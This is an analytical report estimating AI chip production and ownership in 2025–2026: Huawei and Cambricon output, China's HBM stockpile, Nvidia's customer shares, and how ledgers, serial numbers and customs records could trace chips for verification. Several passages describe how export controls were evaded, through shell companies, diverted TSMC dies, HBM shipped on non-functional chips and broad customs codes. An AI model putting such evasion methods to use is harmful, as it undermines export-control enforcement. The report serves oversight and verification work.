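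The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls. He told Congress in June 2025 that Ascend "production capacity" for the year would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) shortened this to "just 200,000", which presents an upper limit as an estimate.

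| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | | | 812,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Mizuho | | | 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 or fewer |

The SemiAnalysis total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's when counted in chips, but it implies 1.46 million dies against 1.05 million. In computing capacity, counting a 910B as about 0.35 H100-equivalents and a 910C as 0.77, it is more than 40% higher.

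Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. That would leave out the many chips whose dies TSMC had made.

### The dies that TSMC made

Export controls barred Huawei from buying these dies, so it bought them through an intermediary, Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, that was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

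Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips* reports that TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after a diverted die was identified, and that TechInsights found TSMC dies when it took apart a 910C.

TSMC's records probably had the right number of wafers under the wrong customer. A company-wide total would not have revealed the problem. At about 665 mm² per die, 77 fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million dies would fill about 38,000 wafers. That is less than 2% of the wafers TSMC made in the 5 nm family in 2025. But TSMC must have had the full layout of the die to print it. Comparing the layouts of large dies with chips bought on the market would be a better check on the customer's identity than the name on the order. The problem may also have continued after Sophgo. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to get network switches and data center processors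 made at TSMC.

The TSMC dies could explain most of the gap between 200,000 and 805,000. SemiAnalysis's totals for 2024 and 2025 together require about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages fail. TSMC's 2.9 million would have been enough in either case. Huawei could therefore have shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025 even if SMIC had made the dies for only 200,000, or for none.

Epoch's stricter definition, which also requires the memory to be Chinese, fits the 200,000 figure less well. CXMT had shipped very little HBM by then, so the count under that definition should be far below 200,000. SemiAnalysis also does not accept 200,000 as a measure of SMIC's output. It expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, many of which could not be finished until more memory was available. The gap therefore probably reflects both different definitions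 and a disagreement about SMIC's output.

The gap between 200,000 and 805,000 Ascends is roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents. This is only about 2% of the world total, but most of Huawei's output for the year. Estimates of Huawei's capacity also reportedly influenced the decision to allow H200 sales to China, and the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about those reports.

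### The memory stockpile

The HBM in these chips was mostly foreign too. On December 2, 2024, the US announced controls on HBM exports to China and required full compliance by December 31. The press had predicted the controls for months, and Chinese buyers stocked up. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million of them between December 2 and December 31. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips.

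This buying seems to account for much of the HBM that had no identified buyer in late 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the unidentified share at about 38% of supply in the last quarter. HBM sales were $18 billion that year, so 38% of an average quarter would be $1.7 billion. Samsung's 7 million stacks would also have cost about $1.7 billion, at 16 gigabytes each and $15 a gigabyte. The match is rough because the last quarter was probably larger than average and older memory is usually cheaper.

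Epoch AI uses a material balance to estimate how much of the stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

| Memory | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| China's stockpile (13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes) | 208.0 |
| Huawei's assumed share (80%) | 166.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with 20% lost in packaging | 121.6 |
| Left for 2026 | 44.8 |

After packaging losses, the remainder is enough for 280,000 910Cs. This number depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. If Huawei got 70%, the remainder would be enough for 150,000 chips, and if it got 90%, for 410,000.

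Some HBM still reached China after the controls took effect. Two companies that dealt in Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly supplied it attached to non-functional chips. Both publish monthly revenue, and analysts noticed sharp rises. Epoch estimates how much HBM they sold by treating revenue above the normal level as HBM sales at $15 a gigabyte, but calls the estimate "highly speculative". Patel and colleagues say the two companies' revenue returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed the trade.

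A shipment large enough to stand out in a small company's accounts can be too small to notice in a world total. Epoch estimates that smuggled HBM will supply 80,000 Ascends in 2026. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory in those chips would be worth about $115 million, or 0.2% of a $59 billion market.

### Cambricon's published totals

Cambricon is a listed company, and its annual report gives exact production and sales totals. In 2025 the company made 127,673 chips and boards and sold 117,436. These totals include small chips for use outside data centers, which Cambricon calls edge products, so Epoch AI has to separate those from the Siyuan 590, the company's main AI chip.

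Epoch starts with 2024. The report says production grew by 409.84% in 2025 and sales by 201.57%, which gives:

*2024 production = 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 ≈ 25,040*

*2024 sales = 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 ≈ 38,940*

Other estimates put 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590 at 25,000 to 26,000. Epoch therefore assumes that all of that year's production was 590s and that the other 13,900 units sold were edge chips. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan a chip. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 would represent about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves about 110,232 AI chips, equivalent to roughly 28,500 H100s.

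The weakest assumption is the price of an edge chip, but it has little effect on the AI chip count, which would drop to 103,000 if the price fell by half in 2025 and rise to almost 114,000 if it doubled. This uncertainty of a few percent is much smaller than that of any estimate available for Huawei. The total could also be wrong if Cambricon counts a board with two chips as one unit.

Cambricon reported 857,057 units in stock at the end of 2025, more than seven times its annual unit sales. They can't all be AI chips. Cambricon's data center products cost it about 26,000 yuan for each 590 sold. At that rate, the stock would have cost around 22 billion yuan, but the company valued its entire inventory, including raw materials, at 4.9 billion. Most of the units are probably cheap or written-down older chips.

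The totals for production, sales and stock don't quite balance either. Cambricon made 10,237 more units than it sold, but its stock rose by only about 5,370. The other 4,870 or so may have been samples, scrap or units for its own use. The table doesn't show which, so an inspector would have to ask Cambricon what happened to them.

Cambricon is a small part of the Chinese market. IDC counted 1.65 million AI cards from Chinese companies in 2025. Huawei and Cambricon together sold 56% of them, which leaves more than 700,000 from other companies. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped about 265,000 of these and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000, but Epoch's sales database covers neither. If the cards from these other companies were as powerful as a Siyuan 590 on average, they would add about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total, but an inspector would still have to find them.

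### What wafers and equipment can limit

SMIC's capacity sets a very loose upper limit on Chinese output. Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Mizuho puts the 910C's yield at about 30%. At that yield and 77 dies per wafer, 45,000 wafers a month would produce 12.5 million good dies a year, enough for about 6 million 910Cs at two dies each. Making 200,000 910Cs would take 3% of the capacity, and making 653,000 would take about 10%. SMIC also makes phone processors on these lines, so we can't tell from total capacity which estimate is right.

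Huawei is also building its own factories through affiliated companies. Patel and colleagues cite reporting that these factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. If it does, SMIC's records would no longer be enough to estimate China's AI chip output.

Equipment sales could help to measure those factories. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A factory can't process more wafers than its slowest group of machines allows, so a full list of its machines would put an upper limit on its output. Foreign toolmakers could provide much of that list, but some machines reach China through third countries, and Chinese firms such as SiCarrier make others. The Dutch company ASML can still sell China an older lithography machine, the NXT:1980, that can print 7 nm-class chips. ASML's sales records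 would show where it delivered each machine but not which chips the buyer printed.

CXMT's total capacity is an equally poor guide. The company could process more than 250,000 memory wafers a month in 2025, but only about 5,000 a month were going to HBM at the end of the year. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that HBM will take 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip, so most of the 2026 increase will not reach finished chips until 2027.

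### Output in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of HBM to hold Huawei to about 300,000 Ascends in 2026 if it couldn't get more from abroad. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, divided by where the memory comes from:

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
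| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR is the main reason for the higher number. It appears to use a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large amounts, so a shortage of HBM doesn't limit its production. An investigator who counts only HBM would miss half of Huawei's output.

Only 510,000 of these chips, about a third, contain foreign memory. Foreign suppliers' records could therefore set an upper limit on estimates for only about a third of Huawei's output in 2026, compared with nearly all of it in 2025. The share will fall further as the stockpile runs out.

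The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch's figure of 750,000 for the 950PR is also a reported plan, not a count. The 1.5 million chips have the computing capacity of about 880,000 H100s, up from 530,000 in 2025. Capacity grows more slowly than the number of chips because a 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, which is less than the older 910C has.

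Other forecasts count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies. At two dies per chip, that is enough for at most 800,000 chips, although the die count is close to Epoch's figure. DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million "high-end" AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, with Huawei accounting for over half. This implies about 900,000 in 2025, just over half of IDC's 1.65 million, so DIGITIMES must be leaving out many of the cards that IDC counts.

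Bloomberg reported that Cambricon's target for 2026 was 500,000 chips, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 or its successor, the 690. Epoch's summary table lists all 500,000 under those two models, which would overstate the number of advanced chips.

Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei has since acknowledged it can't make enough Ascend chips to meet demand. Huawei executive Eric Xu also said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that the company finds market-share data hard to collect.

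### Records inside China

An exact count would require Chinese records. SMIC and Huawei's own factories should know how many good dies they made, CXMT how much memory it delivered, and the packaging firms how many chips they finished. The authorities may also keep a central list, since Sinolytics' *Chinese GPU industry* reports that they appear to coordinate who gets advanced manufacturing capacity, with Huawei first and companies such as Cambricon and T-Head after it.

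Stock market disclosures could reveal a little more. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM* described CXMT as preparing to list its shares. If it lists, it might have to publish production totals, as Cambricon does, though a total for all its memory wouldn't show how much was HBM.

Comparing SMIC's records with CXMT's would be a weaker check than comparing TSMC's with those of the Korean memory makers. Both Chinese companies answer to the same government, which could arrange for false entries to match.

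Inspectors could check China's output without relying on Chinese paperwork by opening a random sample of chips, although they would need access to Chinese data centers to choose the sample. Suppose they opened 100 Ascends of the same model and found TSMC dies in 60. If TSMC's records showed that 2.9 million dies had gone into that model, its total output would have used about 4.8 million. With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be between 50% and 70%, so the total could be between 4.1 million and 5.8 million dies.

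## Who bought the chips?

Most of the uncertainty about who owns AI chips concerns Nvidia chips. Through 2025, Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed, and Huawei sold its Ascends almost entirely to Chinese companies. Nvidia has a much wider range of customers and rarely names them, and many of its chips pass through another company before they reach an owner. Epoch AI divides up its estimate of total Nvidia sales using Nvidia's comments to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own accounts.

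### The large customers' half

In early and mid-2025, Nvidia repeatedly told investors that large cloud providers made up about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter ending January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over 50%, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said this meant the top five, so Meta was now included. The percentage had barely changed even though the group now included another large buyer, so the other four's combined share must have fallen. Epoch estimated that the five accounted for over 55% of data center revenue in the past year.

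In May 2026, Nvidia released a table dividing its past data center revenue between "hyperscale" customers (public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies) and everyone else. Hyperscale customers made up 54.5% of that revenue in the year ending January 2026, very close to Epoch's earlier estimate.

In August Nvidia replaced the table after moving one company into the hyperscale group because that company's business model had changed. It revised the earlier quarters to match, which raised hyperscale's share of the same year's revenue to 64%. Subtracting the old table from the new one shows how much that company had spent.

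| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Hyperscale share, May table | Hyperscale share, August table | Spent by the company that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $39.1 billion | 45% | 57% | $4.7 billion |
| July 2025 | $41.1 billion | 58% | 59% | $0.3 billion |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 59% | 69% | $4.8 billion |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | 54% | 68% | $8.4 billion |
| Year | $193.7 billion | 55% | 64% | $18.1 billion |

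Nvidia has not named the company, which spent about as much as Epoch thinks Amazon or Google did. Benzinga (2026) reported that the investor Gene Munster thinks it is SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. This is plausible, because SpaceX began renting computing capacity to Anthropic in 2026. But Munster put SpaceX at about 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending April 2026, while the two tables imply 6% for the company that moved.

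If the buyer is SpaceX, Epoch's estimate for xAI looks low. Racks of Blackwells cost less than $50,000 per GPU including networking, so $18.1 billion would buy at least 360,000 GPUs, or 900,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that xAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since Epoch counts most of xAI's chips only when they start running, and almost half of the spending came in the last quarter.

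The tables also fit poorly with an earlier Nvidia statement, which put large cloud providers alone at just under 50% for the quarter ending April 2025. The May table gives 45% for a category that should be larger. Nvidia may have grouped its customers differently in 2025.

### Dividing the half among five companies

Epoch relies mainly on two sets of analysts' estimates for individual buyers. The research firm Omdia estimated how many Hopper chips each company bought in 2024, and Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue. Epoch divides the revenue shares by 0.88, because data center sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year. Microsoft's 19% of total revenue becomes about 21% of data center revenue.

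| Buyer | Hoppers bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg) | Share of data center revenue, 2024 (Epoch AI) | Share of data center revenue, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 9.3% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.5% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 5.6% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | | 5% | 7–8% |

Omdia's figures are more useful as ratios than as counts. Its total for Nvidia is well below Epoch's, perhaps because Omdia covered only part of the year. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia counted, but it never confirmed that it bought that many.

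Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, the correction is:

*chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)*

Nvidia sold roughly a million chips from August to October 2025, and Microsoft accounted for 21% of the revenue. That share would correspond to about 210,000 chips, or about 220,000 after a 4% correction for discounts. SemiAnalysis reports discounts of 5% to 10%, which give a correction of 3% to 6%.

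### Checking the shares against capital spending

The hyperscalers publish their capital spending but not how much of it went to AI chips, so Epoch checks whether the purchases it attributes to each company are a plausible share of that total. This check works best for Meta and Microsoft, which depend mostly on Nvidia.

Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. The same share of Nvidia's $193.7 billion in 2025 would be $21.3 billion, or about 30% of Meta's $72 billion in capital spending. But Nvidia's share of Meta's spending had already reached 30% in 2024, and Epoch finds that it would have fallen in 2025, which seems wrong for a company whose spending was growing because of AI. Epoch instead assumed that Meta accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue, which puts its purchases at $25.2 billion, or 35% of its spending, and continues the upward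 trend.

The case for 13% isn't strong, because it assumes that chips took up a growing part of Meta's budget. When Epoch instead estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. For Meta, the difference between 11% and 13% is $3.9 billion, or around 80,000 Blackwells. An inspector could use spending data to rule out a share of 5% or 25%, but not to tell whether a building's worth of chips was missing.

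Capital spending is the main evidence for Oracle, which analysts cover less. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, half as much as Meta, which would suggest that it accounted for 6% of Nvidia's sales. Epoch raised this estimate to 7% or 8% because Oracle said that the "vast majority" of its spending was on equipment and that it leased its buildings. Google's and Amazon's totals are much harder to use because Google also buys large numbers of TPUs and Amazon's budget includes warehouses.

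It is even less certain who bought AMD's chips. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch treats Meta's and Microsoft's shares as high-end estimates and gives Meta a range of 30% to 60% for 2025. AMD disclosed $390 million in sales of its China-market chip, the MI308X, in 2025, which is about 32,500 chips at the $12,000 price Epoch uses.

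### The resulting map

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranked Google first, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. It put the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%. longform.social reproduces Epoch's figures for the other hyperscalers. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows from a world total of 20 million.

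| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12–13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 16–17% |

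The five hyperscalers' shares add up to 71%, the figure Epoch AI now gives. An earlier Epoch AI summary said "about two-thirds". Most of the difference probably comes from a mistake that Epoch AI found in April 2026. It had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, so it had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice. With that extra million, the total would be 21 million, and the hyperscalers' 14.2 million would be 68% of it.

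These figures are for chips sold, many of which were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in use at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. So between a fifth and two-fifths of the capacity listed under these owners could still have been at a server factory, in transit or awaiting installation.

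### Inside "Other"

The "Other" owners are mostly neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. CoreWeave, the largest, has its own row in the table, but Epoch has no full breakdown of the rest. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, Nvidia said that neoclouds had about 3 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025. CoreWeave had 0.85 gigawatts, which Epoch converts to about 780,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the other neoclouds would have had about 2 million, or 60% of the last row. This estimate is rough, because Nvidia did not say whether its gigawatts covered only the computers or also the cooling.

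CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 had less than 0.85 gigawatts between them, and at least 1.3 gigawatts belonged to even smaller companies or to companies outside those regions. An investigator would have to find many small owners to account for that capacity.

Nvidia also reports that 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that foreign governments support. Companies appear to own most of this hardware, and many of them are neoclouds, so adding the sovereign AI and neocloud totals would count some chips twice. The remaining owners include national laboratories and businesses that buy their own servers. Tesla, for example, reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025.

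Customers outside the hyperscale group are the fastest-growing part of the market. They accounted for 31% of Nvidia's data center revenue from August to October 2025 and, based on the figures in secwatch.observer, 44% a year later. Nvidia expected neoclouds to reach 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Unless more of these companies publish their holdings, a record of who owns the chips at the end of 2026 will probably have larger gaps than the one for 2025.

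### What the buyers disclose

Capital spending shows roughly how much a company could have bought. Purchase commitments extend further into the future, but may cover chips that don't exist yet. For instance, Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders with Broadcom for Google's TPUv7 in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom spoke of supplying 1 gigawatt in 2026, which Epoch converts to about 600,000 chips. If the $21 billion bought only those chips, they would cost $35,000 each, far more than Google pays for a TPU, so the orders probably also cover complete racks or later deliveries. Amazon's agreement to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs runs to mid-2028, so almost none of them belong in an inventory today.

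Notes on leases can show that a company depends on buildings or equipment that someone else owns. They usually give amounts of money and lengths of time, but not chip counts or addresses. Depreciation schedules show how long a company expects its servers to last and when it will have fully written off their cost. An owner can keep using a chip after its book value reaches zero, or scrap it earlier, so these schedules are weak evidence of how many chips still work.

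Chip counts are much better evidence, as Amazon's Trainium2 announcement showed, but few companies publish them regularly. Press reports of individual orders are less reliable. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the Abilene site, or $100,000 each, about twice what Epoch thinks they cost. The $40 billion may have included other equipment or a later expansion.

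CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus gives enough information to estimate which chips the company added in 2024, as well as how many. It reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase was therefore 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch's independent estimate for an H100 or H200, including its share of the server and other equipment, is 1,454 watts, so nearly all the new chips were probably those two models.

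For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts, enough to power 333,000 H100s or 217,000 B300s. Epoch assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and estimated that it bought 247,000 chips. The resulting fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion at typical rental prices, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. This is a good check because Epoch did not use CoreWeave's revenue to make the estimate.

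A prospectus from an AI developer is less useful for finding out who owns the chips. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, rented almost all its computing capacity in 2025, so its payments to cloud companies are evidence of how much it used. The exception is hardware it buys itself, such as the TPUs from Broadcom. SpaceX is also publicly traded now, and its accounts could help confirm whether it is the company that Nvidia moved.

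### The name on the invoice

Nvidia's filings identify very large customers only by letter. Fortune (2025) reported that "Customer A" made up 23% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending July 2025 and "Customer B" 16%. Customer A was probably a server maker or distributor that resold most of what it bought, because its 23% was about $10.8 billion, while Epoch's share for Microsoft, the largest final buyer, implies only $8.6 billion.

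The customer's country can mislead too. Nvidia's *Segment Information* reports revenue by where the customer has its headquarters. Taiwanese customers, many of which assemble servers, accounted for around 20% of total revenue in the year ending January 2026, or about $43 billion. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data center revenue from them came from final customers based in the United States and Europe, which leaves 24%, perhaps $10 billion, from final customers based elsewhere. The chips may still be in a different country from the final customer, since an American company can put its chips in Malaysia.

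Nvidia estimates who the final customers are from purchase orders, product specifications, its own sales data and other sources, so it doesn't have a complete record of final owners either. Its estimates should still be much better than an outsider's.

The company that runs the chips may also not be their legal owner. Companies sometimes set up a separate firm, often with outside investors, to own a data center or its equipment and borrow against it. xAI owns its Colossus 2 site in Memphis jointly with outside investors, and Meta's planned Hyperion data center will have a similar structure. In August 2026 Nvidia announced financing platforms with six investment firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, that aim to raise over $500 billion for AI developers' hardware. Some of those chips could end up belonging to entities that an inspector wouldn't recognize.

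Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that Epoch assigns ownership informally, without strict legal criteria, and generally counts jointly owned chips under the technology company. This makes sense for measuring which companies control AI computing. A treaty inspector would also need to know the legal owner, because an order to switch off or surrender chips has to name someone with the authority to comply. Lenders could help identify the legal owner, since a bank that accepts chips as security for a loan has good reason to keep a list of them.

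The building may belong to yet another company. At Abilene, where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. These companies are all American, but the companies involved can also be from different countries. Oracle has rented AI chips to China's ByteDance, and the data centers it uses for Chinese customers are reportedly outside China. If such a building belongs to a landlord in a third country, the chips' owner, host and user are all from different countries. An inventory that lists only one "holder" would leave out two of them.

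Renting also makes it easy to count chips more than once. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, and Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. If each company reported all the chips available to it, the same GPU could appear in two or three totals.

### Joining the ledgers

Investigators could avoid most of these problems by following each sale from one company's books to the next. Suppose Nvidia's ledger shows 100,000 B300s going to an assembler in Taiwan. The assembler's ledger shows 60,000 going to Microsoft, 25,000 to a financing firm that supplies a neocloud, and 12,000 to a distributor in Singapore, with 3,000 still in stock. The distributor's ledger shows that it sold its 12,000 to two small cloud companies. Microsoft's and the financing firm's asset registers match the assembler's figures, but the two small companies' registers list only 11,200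 chips, so investigators can narrow their search from the original 100,000 chips to 800 chips and two companies.

In this example, someone with only Nvidia's ledger would conclude that the assembler owns all the chips, which would be wrong for 97% of them. The assembler's ledger corrects most of this error, but it can't show whether the distributor resold its chips, or to whom. The buyers' registers show who claims to own the chips now, but only rental contracts would show who uses them.

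For the real market, the assemblers' ledgers would probably help most. They could show whether Meta bought 11% or 13% of Nvidia's output and break "Other" down by company. Their stock and delivery dates would also show how many of the 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents awaiting use at the end of 2025 the assemblers still held. A few companies could supply much of this data. If Customers A and B are both server makers or distributors, their two ledgers would cover 39% of Nvidia's revenue for that quarter.

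The work would be slower at the buyers' end of the supply chain. A hyperscaler's asset register may list a whole rack as one item, so investigators would need the assembler's parts list to convert racks into GPUs. They would also need registers from dozens of neoclouds in many countries, and some of these companies are too small to publish accounts.

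## Can serial numbers and shipping papers follow an individual chip?

In the B300 example, the companies' ledgers showed that 800 chips were missing, but not which 800. If every company had recorded serial numbers, investigators would know which GPUs to look for and could recognize one that turned up in another country. AI chips carry unique numbers, but each company tends to record a different one, and the link between those numbers is often lost when the chip changes hands.

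### The numbers a chip carries

Chipmakers commonly burn a code into each logic die during testing. In Nvidia's Tegra processors, which go into cars and game consoles, the code identifies the factory, the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Nvidia's data center GPUs probably have a similar code. In that case, an investigator could trace a finished B200 back to its wafers, but only if the packaging log lists which two dies went into each package.

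On a board, the chip has two more numbers. Nvidia's documentation for nvidia-smi, the command that displays a GPU's status, describes a serial number that matches the one printed on the board and a GPU ID that appears on no label. Both are unique and permanent. A warehouse worker can scan the serial number, but reading the GPU ID requires a running machine. Some boards, such as the GB200's, hold more than one GPU, so a board's serial number doesn't always identify a single chip.

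The assembler gives the finished server its own serial number, and the rack may have another. From then on, invoices and asset registers normally list those numbers, because customers buy servers and racks, not individual GPUs.

Recent Nvidia data center GPUs also contain a secret cryptographic key. A remote computer can check a chip by sending it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key, and the computer checks the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. This process, called attestation, is much better evidence that the chip is genuine than a printed label is.

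Warranty records can show who had a chip long after its sale, because an owner who wants a replacement has to supply a serial number. But they cover only chips that fail, and someone with a smuggled GPU is unlikely to file a claim. Replacing a board also makes the server's original parts list wrong.

The table gives the likely weak points, though practices differ between companies.

| Identifier | Who records it | Where the link is likely to break |
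|---|---|---|
| Die code | TSMC and the testing firm | At packaging, if the log doesn't match dies to packages |
| Board serial number and GPU ID | Nvidia and the server assembler | At the sale of the server, when invoices switch to the server's number |
| Server or rack serial number | The assembler and the first buyer | At resale, or when someone removes a board |
| Cryptographic key | Nvidia | When the chip is off or disconnected |
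| Warranty and repair records | Nvidia, the assembler and repair firms | When the warranty ends or the owner uses an outside repair shop |

Tracing a recovered chip is therefore much easier than finding a missing one. Given a board's serial number, Nvidia should be able to name the assembler that bought it, and the assembler should be able to name its own customer. Following a missing chip forward requires every later reseller to have recorded the number.

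A company that Nvidia refuses to supply can still buy from Nvidia's customers, as the Singapore firm Megaspeed reportedly did. Jensen Huang said at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that such indirect sales make Nvidia's chips hard to monitor, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) had already warned that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to learn who held a chip after export.

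Chip companies used to track chips by having employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This is expensive, and hardly practical for millions of chips a year.

### What customs declarations and bills of lading contain

A customs declaration normally lists the exporter, the importer, and the goods' description, customs code, quantity, weight, value and country of origin. A bill of lading is a shipping company's receipt for the cargo, and an air waybill does the same job for air freight. Both list the sender, the recipient, the number of packages, the weight and the route. None of these forms normally requires a chip's serial number. A packing list may include the servers' serial numbers, but it usually stays with the companies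 involved.

Customs codes are too broad to identify AI chips. In the international system, code 8542.31 covers processors of every kind, including those for phones. Code 8473.30 covers computer parts, from GPU boards to metal cases, and 8471.50 covers processing units, including both AI servers and ordinary web servers. One chip could cross three borders under three codes, first as a bare package, then on a board and finally inside a server, so adding up the totals for the three codes would count it three times.

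Trade totals are still useful for spotting sudden changes. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reported that Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024. That total doesn't give a chip count, because $3.6 billion would buy about 164,000 GPUs at $22,000 each but 72,000 at $50,000. It also doesn't show how many stayed in Malaysia.

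Even a detailed declaration can mislead. The named recipient may be a freight forwarder, and "computer parts" may be an accurate description of a box of H100s. People can also lie on the form. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, says US authorities have responded by hiding tracking devices in shipments they consider high-risk. A tracker doesn't rely on the paperwork, but it shows only where the box is, so it can't locate the chips once someone unpacks them.

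### What C4ADS found in trade records

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, conducted the best recent test of public shipping records. Using trade data from Southeast Asia, Chinese government records and company registers, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

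That is an average of $268,000 per shipment, close to the price of one server with eight H100s. If all the shipments were H100s at around $25,700 each, they contained about 520 GPUs, or closer to 380 if the price included complete servers. By one estimate, more than 450,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If that is roughly right, the trade records showed about one smuggled chip in a thousand.

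C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, for two reasons. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it would have missed a shipment described as "servers". Its Chinese government records also cover only July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026, although the 50 shipments come from a longer run of trade data.

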